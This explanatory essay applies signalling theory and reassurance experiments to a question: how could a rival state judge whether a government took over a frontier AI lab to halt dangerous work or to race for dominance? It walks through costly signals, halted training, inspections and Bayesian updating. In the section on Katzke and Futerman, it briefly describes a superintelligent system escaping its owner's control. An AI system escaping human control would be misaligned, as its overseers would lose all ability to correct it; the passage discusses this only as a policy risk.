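# How a rival state could tell whether an AI lab was seized to stop it or to win a race

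## What a rival must tell apart, and what it can see

A handful of mostly American companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and politicians have begun to talk openly about the state taking control of these companies. A government might do this because it thinks their work is too dangerous and wants to stop or slow it, or because it wants to direct and speed up the work to reach more powerful systems before anyone else. A rival state would have to work out which reason applied, mostly from outside and perhaps with little time, and its judgment would shape whether it waited, raced or attacked.

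As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a government seizing a leading AI developer. President Trump said in September that he would not nationalise the leading laboratories but might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

### What a government would be taking

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. To train it, developers run it on text, code, images and other data. Software compares the model's output with the output it should have produced, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then reward the model in further rounds of training for following instructions and completing tasks. The arithmetic runs on thousands of specialised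 chips wired together in data centres. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and "compute" can mean either the operations or the chips that perform them.

A government that takes over a developer gets its chips, data centres, finished weights and research staff, some of which are easier to see from abroad than others. Satellites can find a data centre because it is a large building with a heavy power supply. The weights are a file that someone can copy and run elsewhere, on far fewer chips than training needed, and the government would still own the weights from the last run even if it halted all training. The staff know how to make the next model, and a rival can learn where they work far more easily than what they work on.

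### Forms a takeover could take

The mildest measure is an order that leaves the owners in place. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president intervene in private companies, usually to make them supply the military in wartime. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that senior defence officials had considered using it to press Nvidia, the chipmaker, to reinstate its chief executive. One person familiar with the talks said the law could force the company to shift production to military projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* reports that a Pentagon official denied the conversations happened.

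A bill before Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create the opposite kind of power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rival could learn a little from which law the government used, since officials use the older act to get more out of a company and would use the new one to get less. But the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and that a company offers to others, so a government could use it to shut down a public product while continuing work on an unreleased model in the same building.

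A government can also tighten control without any act that an outsider could date. By mid-October 2026, the Trump administration had not published its framework for AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing them with foreign governments. That month, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

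An equity stake is more visible, but it need not bring control. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites a Cato Institute count of 41 companies in which the federal government has taken stakes during Trump's second term. The article's examples come from chips, minerals and steel, and none is an AI developer. The government got about 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, but it got no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government's "golden share" in US Steel, by contrast, lets it veto some of the company's decisions.

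In June, Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public" when the idea of government stakes in AI developers came up, according to Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* says that in July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each put 5% of their equity into a government-run fund. When interviewers asked Trump about stakes again in September, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in the company, according to Stan. The reason given in these exchanges was largely a share of the profits, rather than stopping a lab or winning a race, the two motives a rival would worry about.

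The American government could go further and force a lab's owners to sell. The constitution lets it take private property, including company shares, if it pays just compensation. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) gives the example of a company with 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or 51% for $102 million, and control the company either way. Under Anthropic's planned structure, a trust will control a special share that appoints most of the board, and the founders will have another that carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim on the company's economic value. If the government took only those two shares, it would control Anthropic and might owe well under the $1.4 trillion at which the company hopes to list. Porcaro expects lawsuits, departing engineers and a sceptical court. A president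 who acted without Congress would also face a legal challenge for doing so.

In that analysis, Porcaro calls the reason for such a seizure "almost immaterial", because the legal act would be the same whether the company was close to a technology that nobody can control or a war had broken out. But by the same analysis, the remaining shareholders would have an easier claim for compensation if the government took 51% and then shut the company down than if it ran the business much as before. A halt could therefore cost the government more in court than continued development would, and a rival could follow the case in the newspapers.

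Some people openly advocate full nationalisation, in which the state takes the whole company. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not hold. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, has warned his peers that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize".

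### Safety seizures, race seizures and the cases between

A safety seizure is a government takeover of an AI developer meant to stop or slow dangerous development. A race seizure is a takeover meant to reach more powerful AI before rivals do. In signalling theory, the branch of game theory that studies how actions reveal hidden facts, the concealed motive is the state's type. In the simplest models, each state has one fixed type. Real governments are likely to differ from these models in at least two ways.

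A government may have both motives at once. It might shut down work on systems that improve themselves without human direction because it fears them, while pushing ahead with AI for cyber operations because it also fears the rival. The rival would then do better to ask which lines of work have stopped, and which of the remaining ones threaten it, than to ask whether the takeover is "really" about safety.

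A government may also halt sincerely and race later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the type shift problem. The decision-makers can be replaced, and those who stay can change their aims, particularly once great power comes within reach. In late 2026, American politics could produce a shift in either direction. Trump has rejected calls to slow development. The Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, and one of their members, Yassamin Ansari, wants an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Because a government's motive can change after a seizure, a rival also has to ask how hard the halt would be to reverse.

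### What both kinds have in common

Much of what a rival would notice first has a good explanation under either motive.

| What the rival sees | Why a safety seizure would include it | Why a race seizure would include it |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and tight controls around the weights | A thief could carry on the dangerous work elsewhere | A thief could hand the lead to a rival |
| Limits on staff travel and new jobs | Researchers could restart the project at another company | Researchers could take their knowledge abroad |
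| An end to published research | Papers could teach others the dangerous methods | Papers could help competitors catch up |
| State control of data centres | Officials must make sure that nobody resumes training | Officials want the chips for their own project |

The public arguments for taking control of a lab to stop it also overlap with those for taking control to win a race. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of these companies as a national duty, and a government with either aim could make the same argument. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) criticizes advocates of state ownership for appealing to safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth alike.

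Seeing soldiers at the data centre doesn't help the rival tell the two motives apart if it would expect them under either one. More specific details can help. For example, if the state bars researchers from all AI work, that is better evidence of a halt than if it moves them to a military site. But the security measures make such details hard for the rival to see.

### How much a signal is worth

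Someone buying a used car faces the same difficulty, because the seller knows whether the car is sound and the buyer does not. "It runs beautifully" is cheap talk, since the seller can say it just as easily whether it is true or false. Washing the car takes a little effort, but every seller does it. A year's warranty is more informative, because a seller who knows that the gearbox is failing expects to pay for the repair and so is less willing to offer the warranty. The warranty is an informative costly signal, which is an action requiring a sacrifice that one type is less willing to make. A sacrifice that both types would make equally readily does not help the buyer tell them apart, however large it is.

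Suppose that 90 in 100 sellers of sound cars offer the warranty, and 30 in 100 sellers of bad ones do. The offer is then three times as likely to come from a seller of a sound car, so its likelihood ratio is three. The washed car has a ratio of one. The buyer's conclusion should also depend on prior trust, the probability they gave to the car being sound before seeing any signal. A buyer who began at 50% should move to 75% after the offer. One who thought only a tenth of the cars on that street were sound should move from 10% to 25%, and would probably still not buy. If sellers of bad cars never offered warranties, the types would separate, and an offer would show that the car was sound. If every seller offered one, the types would pool, and the buyer would learn nothing from the offer.

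For a seizure, the likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation under a safety seizure divided by its probability under a race seizure. A rival's prior trust may well be low. "We're winning against the world by a lot, and I want to keep winning," Trump said of AI in an interview that TIME (2026) published in October. This is cheap talk too, though a government trying to reassure others would avoid it. A rival also may not have thought of the company as private before the seizure. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's finding, from research on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, made by Google's DeepMind laboratory, that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the company's capabilities to American state power.

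Four actions might carry a ratio well above one.

- **Halted training** gives up time, which a state in a race can least afford, although a short pause costs little and AI companies paused training in 2026 for reasons of their own.
- **Published compute caps**, declared upper limits on the compute for one training run or one project, are cheap talk until somebody can check them.
- **Inspection offers** should come harder to a government with a secret project to hide. One that has honestly halted still has weights to protect, and might refuse for that reason.
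- **Forgone capability** means giving up something useful at real cost, for instance by destroying weights or dismantling a cluster of chips. It should hurt a racing state most, provided that no copy survives.

How large the cost has to be before a racing state would refuse to pay it is a matter for formal models.

### What a misreading costs

A rival that mistakes a halt for a race may sabotage or bomb a project that was already winding down. It may also spend heavily on its own programme and drop precautions to keep pace, a reaction that Patell and Guest list among the dangers of such fears. This may bring on the hazard that the seizure was supposed to remove. A government that was attacked after stopping would have little reason to stop again.

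If the rival makes the opposite mistake and takes a seizure meant to win a race for one meant to stop the lab, it loses time to respond. At worst, it finds that the other state already has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on the others and keep that position. A rival that takes this possibility seriously may act on a fairly modest probability of a race, because it might not get another chance. Patell and Guest think that a government in the rival's situation could even accept a risk of nuclear war.

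Researchers disagree about how likely such preventive action is. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim that rivals would sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance. Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak (2025) estimate that AI probably will not cause a major war. Patell and Guest place these views at opposite extremes on the likelihood of preventive conflict, but both could be true, because a cyberattack could wreck a training run without starting a war. No state has yet had to decide whether to take preventive action over AI, so both positions rest on argument rather than past cases.

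Part of the disagreement is about whether a decisive advantage is possible at all. The leading state would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to something short of disaster, and Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could achieve this. They add that perception may matter more than what is technically possible, since a government can act on a fear that later proves baseless. But a rival might also doubt that the advantage is attainable, that the other state is close to it, or that the other state would use it to destroy anyone, and each doubt makes an attack look less worthwhile. A government that really has stopped the lab could therefore avert an attack with signals that fall well short of proof, if they lower the rival's estimate of the likelihood of a race below the point at which an attack seems worth the risk.

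## What signalling theory requires of a credible halt

Political scientists have long studied how a state can show that it means no harm when a hostile state would say the same thing. Most of their models concern armies and treaties, but a government that had halted an AI lab would face the same problem. The models help identify which actions a government trying to win the AI race would refuse to copy.

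### Kydd's reassurance game

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are readier than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He developed the idea as a game with two rounds, which Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, later ran with people in a laboratory. In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each player is either benign or hostile and does not know the other's type. Yoder and Haynes give these payoffs:

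| What happens | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| The player cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Benign and hostile players lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other side defects. If the other side cooperates, a benign player prefers to cooperate too, while a hostile player prefers to exploit its partner, so only the hostile player gives up a gain by holding back.

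The first round is a trial, with the payoffs in the table multiplied by a weight, α. An α of 0.5 makes the first round worth half as much as the second. Each player then sees what the other did and revises its trust that the other is benign. Hostile players always defect in the second round because they have nothing left to gain from pretending. With these payoffs, a benign player should cooperate in the second round only if its trust is at least 50%.

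Suppose both players start with 30% trust. Unless the first round raises it, both will defect in the second round even if both are benign. Now suppose benign players cooperate in the first round and afterwards trust anyone else who did.

A hostile player that cooperates to pass as benign loses α in the first round. It then has a 30% chance of facing a benign partner whom it can exploit for 2 points in the second round, an expected gain of 0.6. So it will pretend if α is below 0.6 and defect at once if α is higher.

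By cooperating, a benign player gains α + 2 if the other player is benign and loses α if the other is hostile. If it believes there is a 30% chance that the other is benign, cooperating is worthwhile as long as α is no more than 1.5. When α is between 0.6 and 1.5, benign players cooperate and hostile ones defect, so each player's first move reveals its type.

Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the players trust each other at the start, but it narrows as trust falls. With the payoffs above and 10% trust, it runs only from 0.2 to 0.25. A government would have to choose a small first step of almost exactly the right size, without knowing exactly how much its rival trusted it.

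Outside the range, the first round reveals less. If trust is high and the first-round stakes are low, everyone cooperates at first and the hostile players defect later. If trust is low and the stakes are high, everyone defects in both rounds. If both are low, hostile players sometimes pretend to be benign, and benign players respond by cooperating only some of the time.

For a seized lab, the first round might be a halt to one large training run, with an invitation to the rival to do the same. A halt of only a week would carry so little risk that a government that had seized the lab to race would willingly make it too. Destroying its best model on the first day could leave the government helpless against a rival that carried on, so even one that sincerely wanted to stop might not dare to do it.

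### Four ways of paying for a signal

Kydd's game does not specify what form the cost should take. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two forms. Leaders sink costs when they spend money they cannot recover, for example on mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they arrange to be worse off later if they break their word, usually because voters would punish them. Reiter traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed in the 1950s that states could make their commitments credible by making it impossible or too costly to back out.

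Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that sunk costs and tied hands differ both in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and in whether the cost depends on what the sender goes on to do. Combining these two distinctions gives four types of cost, including two that Fearon had not described. Installment costs fall due later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. The sender incurs reducible costs now but can recover part of them through its later conduct. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters, which cost money at once but reduce its losses if it goes to war.

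A government that had halted a lab could incur all four:

| | The cost does not depend on later conduct | The cost depends on later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| **The government pays now** | Sunk cost: compensation for the lab's shareholders | Reducible cost: a deposit of chips abroad, which it gets back if the halt holds |
| **The government pays later** | Installment cost: years of guarding idle data centres | Tied hands: a public promise that would cost its leaders votes if they restarted training |

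CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples included public commitments to test models, licensing rules for algorithms, tools to account for chip use in data centres, and spending on models that are easier to interpret. These might show that a country is careful with AI, but a state racing for dominance would also want to test and understand its models.

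CSET added that commitments are more credible when public officials and company leaders send compatible messages. A seizure would make such agreement less reassuring, because the government would then control what the company said.

Real acts often combine several types of cost, which can make bluffing easier. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilising an army both costs a state money and improves its chances of winning a war. He found that bluffing can be worthwhile when one act does both, but not in models where a signal only sinks costs or only ties hands. A government that takes over a lab likewise spends money and loses political support, but ends up better placed to race.

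### Patell and Guest's model

In Kydd's game, the two sides are equally strong in both rounds. A state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage will soon be much stronger than its rival, and Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's approach to this situation. They consider a State A that is developing powerful AI and a State B that fears it. The game has three steps:

1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive, and only A learns which. A then sends a signal of size m.
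2. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. If B attacks, the game ends.
3. If B waited, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it at B's expense.

Each side loses c if there is an attack. If A exploits its advantage, B loses V_B, which is larger than c, and A gains V_D if it is aggressive or nothing if it is restrained. If A leaves the advantage unused, both sides get zero. A also loses m, at a time and under conditions that depend on the type of signal.

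To illustrate the results with invented numbers, suppose each side loses 10 from an attack, B loses 100 if A dominates it, and an aggressive A gains 50 from dominating B.

Suppose first that the signal is a sunk cost. If A is restrained, it would pay up to 10 to avoid losing 10 in an attack. If A is aggressive, it would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the same loss and also keep its chance to win 50. An aggressive A would therefore match any payment a restrained A would make, so B would learn nothing from the payment. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A owes them whether or not it exploits its advantage.

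Tied hands can work only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from dominance, or V_D ≤ m, which here means a penalty of 50 or more. If the penalty were only 20, an aggressive A would make the promise, wait until B could no longer stop it, and then break it for a net gain of 30. With a large enough penalty, both types would make the promise and keep it, so B would be safe from either type but still would not know A's motive.

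Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary political penalties could be so large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it. Other states normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant state might no longer care about those. A sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer.

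They see more promise in reducible costs, such as a large deposit that A would forfeit if it broke its word. The deposit would have to meet the same condition, V_D ≤ m. A could place many of its chips in a country over which it had little control and keep using them remotely. For a halt, A would also have to give up remote access, because otherwise it could keep training on the deposited chips. An aggressive A with superior weapons might also retake its deposit by force, although the host could reduce this risk by destroying the chips as soon as it saw A break its promise.

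The two types separate only in an unusual case. An aggressive A would have to fear B catching up so much that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 60 (V_D + c). A would then refuse to make the promise, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

Patell and Guest then drop the assumption that A's type is fixed. They suppose that B believes A is restrained today but has a probability p of turning aggressive before it gains the advantage. B's expected loss is p × V_B if it waits and c if it attacks, so waiting is better only if p is no greater than c/V_B. With the numbers above, B should attack once p exceeds 10%, even if it is sure that A's present leaders are sincere. The calculation assumes that an aggressive A would exploit its advantage. A penalty that still exceeded the gain from dominance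 would restrain the new leaders as well as the old ones.

Patell and Guest model restraint in using an advantage and explicitly leave out refusal to build the AI that would provide it. In their game, player A always gains the advantage unless player B attacks. But a government that really halted a lab would give up some of its chance of gaining the advantage, which is a different kind of cost from those in their model.

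### Why forgone capability is different

Patell and Guest find that an aggressive state will match any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept, while Kydd finds that a benign state can always find a signal that a hostile one will not copy. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of sacrifice. A payment of $10 billion takes the same amount from both types of state and leaves a racing state's hopes of dominance intact. In Kydd's game, a hostile player that sends the signal gives up a chance to exploit its partner, which a benign player did not want anyway. Forgoing capability resembles the sacrifice in Kydd's game, because a state that gives up the means of dominance loses more if it was planning to dominate others.

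Using the same invented numbers, suppose a government expects a 50% chance of attack if it sends no signal. Carrying on openly is worth 20 to a racing government, which has an even chance of gaining 50 or losing 10. If paying a fee of 3 removed the risk of attack, it would end up with 47, so it would pay. Now suppose the rival will hold off only if the government seals most of its chips, which costs 3 in lost commercial use and cuts the chance of reaching dominance to one in five. Sealing them would leave the racing government with only 7, so it would carry on openly instead. A safety government would lose 3 by sealing the chips and could expect to lose 5 by refusing, so it would seal them.

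But if the racing government were certain of an attack, it would seal the chips too, because 7 is better than losing 10. Sealing them would then no longer reveal its motive. The rival would still be safer than if the government had paid a fee, because a racer with few chips is less likely to win.

Giving up capability also hurts sincere governments. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains that a credible signal must hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one. A state that intends to fight loses nothing by promising to, since it will never face the penalty for backing down. States that want to reassure others have fewer signals of this kind, and most of the usual ways to reassure, such as cutting armed forces, leave them more exposed to attack. A government that sealed its chips out of fear of its own AI would likewise be weaker against any third country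 that kept training. It might therefore choose a smaller sacrifice, which a racing government could copy more easily.

Yoder identifies a further difficulty that would apply to a seizure. A hostile state whose power is growing has good reason to behave well until it is stronger. In the early 2000s, American observers could not tell whether China's cooperation with US-led institutions reflected its aims or only its relative weakness. A government that had just taken over the world's leading lab could be in a similar position, with much to gain from behaving well for a year or two.

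A rival also may not know which of the government's aims an action reflects. Yoder notes that a state with hostile aims tends to attribute its worrying conduct to an aim that matters less to other states, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. A government might halt its work on self-improving AI but continue its cyber research, saying that the research protects hospitals and banks. This could be true, but the rival would care more about that research than about everything that had stopped.

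A rival can reduce the reward for pretending. Yoder suggests limited opposition whatever the other state does, so that a hostile state cannot escape all opposition by acting friendly. The rival could keep up its own AI research and export restrictions at a moderate level even after a convincing halt, and still take the halt seriously.

### Ranking the four signals

What matters for each signal is how much more it would cost a racing government than a safety government.

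The first sign of a credible halt is that the government gives up capability. A racing government needs chips, weights and researchers to win, while a government that wants to stop dangerous work has much less use for them. The racer would still imitate this sacrifice if it had kept a copy of the weights, could replace the chips within months, or had a secret second cluster. It might also give up old hardware it no longer needed.

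Inspection is the next most informative signal, provided that the government lets inspectors in rather than just inviting them. A racing government that let them in would have to move its secret work or risk exposure, which would delay it and might provoke an attack. It would still offer inspections if it expected the rival to decline or if it could choose which buildings were inspected. Inspectors could learn sensitive secrets whether the government was racing or halting, so refusing to admit them is weaker evidence of a race than admitting them is of a halt.

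A halt to training sets back a racing government more with every month it lasts. A short halt is weak evidence of an intention to stop, because a racing government could use the time to install security and reorganise the staff, which it might need to do after a takeover anyway. It would also be more willing to halt training if it had just finished a powerful model and mainly wanted the chips to run it.

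A published compute cap is one of the weakest signals until somebody can check it. A racing government could announce a limit above anything it planned to use, or break a lower limit in secret. Even a cap it obeyed might not slow it much if better methods let it get more from the same computing power. With good checks and a limit well below what the next model would need, a cap could be more informative than a brief halt, because it would restrict future training runs as well as the current one.

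### Adding up two signals

Signals that are too weak on their own may be enough together. The following example is only an illustration, and its probabilities are invented.

Suppose a rival's prior trust is 0.30, so it expects 300 of every 1,000 seizures to be safety seizures and 700 to be race seizures. It thinks 90% of safety governments would publicly halt training, and 30% of racing governments would do so to deceive. If it sees a halt, it can rule out the governments that would not have halted, which leaves 270 safety seizures and 210 race seizures. The probability of a safety seizure therefore rises to 0.56.

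The government then seals most of its chips where the rival can see them. The rival thinks 60% of safety governments would do this, but only 5% of racing ones. If the two signals are independent, meaning a racer that has halted is no more likely than any other racer to seal its chips, 162 safety seizures and about 10 race seizures remain. The probability that the seizure was for safety is now 0.94.

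Suppose also that an attack would do the rival a tenth as much harm as being dominated, so that c/V_B is 0.10. The rival should then wait only if it puts the probability of a race at 10% or less. Patell and Guest derive this threshold for the chance that the government's motive changes later, but the same arithmetic applies if the rival doubts that motive now.

| What the rival sees | Probability of a safety seizure | Probability of a race seizure | Better choice for the rival |
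|---|---|---|---|
| Neither signal | 30% | 70% | Attack |
| A public halt alone | 56% | 44% | Attack |
| Sealed chips alone | 84% | 16% | Attack |
| Both, if they are independent | 94% | 6% | Wait |
| Both, if every government that seals its chips also halts | 84% | 16% | Attack |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the signals being independent. Nobody can train a model on sealed chips, so a government that seals most of its chips has more or less halted already. If every government that sealed its chips would also have announced a halt, the announcement would add no further evidence, and the probability of a race would stay at 16%, above the threshold.

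Even a weaker link between the signals could change the rival's choice. A racing government that was staging a deception might do so thoroughly. If 10% of the racers that halted also sealed their chips, instead of 5%, the probability of a race after both signals would be about 11%, and the rival would do better to attack. A government that wanted to reassure its rival would therefore gain more from a second signal that a deceiver would find hard to send for a different reason than the first, such as dismissing the research team in a way the rival could confirm for itself.

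The result also depends on the rival's prior trust. If that were below 20%, even two independent signals would leave the probability of a race above 10%. If both signals had brought that probability down to 6%, the rival could accept only about a 4% chance that a sincere government would later change its aims. In a country with regular elections, the rival might well put that chance higher. Sealed chips would help if new leaders needed a long time to bring them back into use, because the rival would have time to notice the change and respond.

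This arithmetic may also overstate the appeal of an attack, because it assumes that the attack would succeed and that a race seizure would otherwise end in domination. If only half of race seizures would end that way, the rival could tolerate a 20% probability of a race, and the sealed chips alone would be enough to reassure it. The arithmetic also assumes that the rival can see what the government has done, which tight security may prevent.

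### Whether both sides would rather stop

The example began with prior trust of 30%, but the rival might start higher if it believed that no sensible government would want to win the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that informed governments should take this view of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would do better to race whatever the other did.

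In one illustrative trust dilemma, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees at least an 11% chance that the other will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, it would need a 50% chance. This would still be a trust dilemma, but each state would need much better evidence that the other would hold back before it stopped.

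Katzke and Futerman derive these payoffs from an assumption made by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat the world's armies would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rapid leap in capability and the pressure of a race would each make loss of control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is.

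The argument's weak point is that leaders may not share its premise about loss of control. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, an outcome it considers just as bad. A government that cares most about its own survival would then build the system, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than 20%. Katzke and Futerman reply that it would still prefer that neither country build one. On these numbers, it would hold back if inspections or other evidence convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10%. But a president who put the risk of losing control at 1% would want that chance to be below 1%, and hardly any evidence could provide such certainty.

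Their argument also assumes that states seek survival rather than dominance. A leader who wanted dominance and expected to keep control of the system would have a large V_D in Patell and Guest's model. This leader would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even if sure that the other side had stopped. A leader who expected to lose control of the system would gain little from it, so V_D would be small or even negative, and a halt would be a relief as well as a sacrifice. The rival therefore needs to know whether the leaders who seized the lab believe they could lose control of the technology. A speech about the danger would not show this, because it would be cheap talk.

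## How people judge restraint in experiments

Signalling models assume that when a state makes a sacrifice, its rival updates its estimate of that state's motives by the right amount. Real people may be too suspicious or too trusting to do this. Political scientists have tested the assumption by paying people to play reassurance games in a laboratory, and by giving survey respondents stories about foreign governments and varying a single detail. None of the experiments below concerns AI, but they show how people react when a state they distrust gives something up or makes a promise.

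### Kydd's game with real players

Yoder and Haynes ran Kydd's two-round game at Purdue University with 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. Each session had 24 to 43 games, and players got a new random partner for each one. The computer assigned types at random, and players knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The stakes of the first round also varied over six levels, from a fifth of the second round's value to double it.

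In the second round, two benign players earned $1 each if both cooperated and 33 cents each if both defected. A player who cooperated with a defector got nothing. A hostile player could earn 67 cents by cooperating with a cooperative partner, or $1 by exploiting one. Between the rounds, each player guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if correct, and said how confident they were. Yoder and Haynes could therefore compare how informative a signal really was with how informative the players thought it was.

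The players responded to the stakes much as Kydd's theory predicts. When the first round's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.4, hostile players became much less willing to cooperate. Benign players cooperated at about the same rate until the weight exceeded 0.6, when they began to drop out. If governments behave similarly, one that extended a token pause to several months could gain a good deal of credibility before the risk to itself became serious.

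Benign players sent under 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were benign. Benign players were then less than 1.5 times as likely as hostile ones to cooperate at the lowest stakes, and nearly 5.7 times as likely at the highest. The table applies these rough likelihood ratios to rivals with different levels of prior trust.

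| Trust before the signal | Trust after the cheapest signal | Trust after the costliest signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 39% |
| 30% | 39% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 70% | 78% | 93% |

A rival that stood to lose ten times as much from being dominated as from an attack would want to be 90% sure of a benign motive before it waited. Of the rivals in the table, only the one that began 70% sure would get there, and only after the riskiest signal, which was cooperating in a trial round worth twice as much as the round it was meant to prepare for. To send a signal like that, a government would have to give up more on the first day of its halt than it had left to lose afterwards.

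### Why benign pairs still ended in conflict

Yoder and Haynes chose settings that favoured cooperation. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, their model predicted that two benign players would always cooperate in the second round. With all levels of trust combined, the highest rate of cooperation between benign pairs was just over 40%, at a weight of 0.6. Even when players knew that their partner had a two-in-three chance of being benign, the rate peaked at 54%.

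The results were worse under low trust, where the chance was one in three. At intermediate stakes, where reassurance should work best, at least one member of 60–80% of benign pairs still defected in the second round. The experiment supports Kydd's mechanism but not his optimism about distrustful states.

These failures may have occurred because some benign players did not dare to cooperate in the first round, which left their partners no signal to believe, or because others saw a cooperative signal but did not trust it enough to cooperate. A government that has already halted its lab has sent the signal, so the 60–80% figure probably overstates its chance of failure. But the rival would still have to believe the halt, and the government would have less control over that.

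Many players were also too pessimistic. Benign players defected in the first round 43% of the time when cooperating would have earned them more on average, given how the others actually played. For example, under high trust with a first-round weight of 0.6, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

Fear of losing money may explain some of this, but the players' guesses about their partners suggest that those who defected also read less into a partner's cooperation. When a partner cooperated, the trust of benign players who had cooperated themselves rose by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 19 points for those who had defected when cooperation made sense. The defectors also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65% of the time compared with 79% for the cooperators. Practice did not help, since players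 behaved much the same in the later games of a session as in the earlier ones.

Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a reasonable response to uncertainty. If so, a rival's reaction to a halted lab would depend partly on which officials assessed it. A costly halt would still be worth making with a distrustful rival, because players trusted costlier signals more. But the government should expect the halt to reassure the rival less than the models imply, and plan to send further signals.

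### When the rival's wishes are unclear

In a second laboratory experiment, reported in *Mutual uncertainty and credible reassurance*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) studied issues on which states do not know what the other side would regard as cooperative. They found that this uncertainty led senders to reveal what they really wanted. A sender that wants to deceive has to know what would please the other side. Without that knowledge, it has less reason to depart from its own preferences, so its behaviour is more informative.

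Receivers in this experiment formed more accurate beliefs about the senders, but they did not become more confident in those beliefs. A rival could therefore judge a halt correctly and still feel too unsure to call off an attack.

The result also suggests a drawback to the rival publishing a list of steps that would reassure it. A list would help a sincere government choose the right sacrifice, but a racing government could take the listed steps and continue with whatever the list omitted. The rival might do better to ask for a few large steps that are hard to fake and watch what else the government does without being asked.

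### Sceptics and costly signals

Players in the laboratory game had no history with each other, but citizens and officials usually have firm views about a foreign adversary, which can affect how they interpret its actions. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, studied this with two survey experiments on the American public about the Iran nuclear negotiations. On average, costly signals made respondents trust Iran more. But the people who changed their minds most were those who had needed the least reassurance, so opinion became more polarised.

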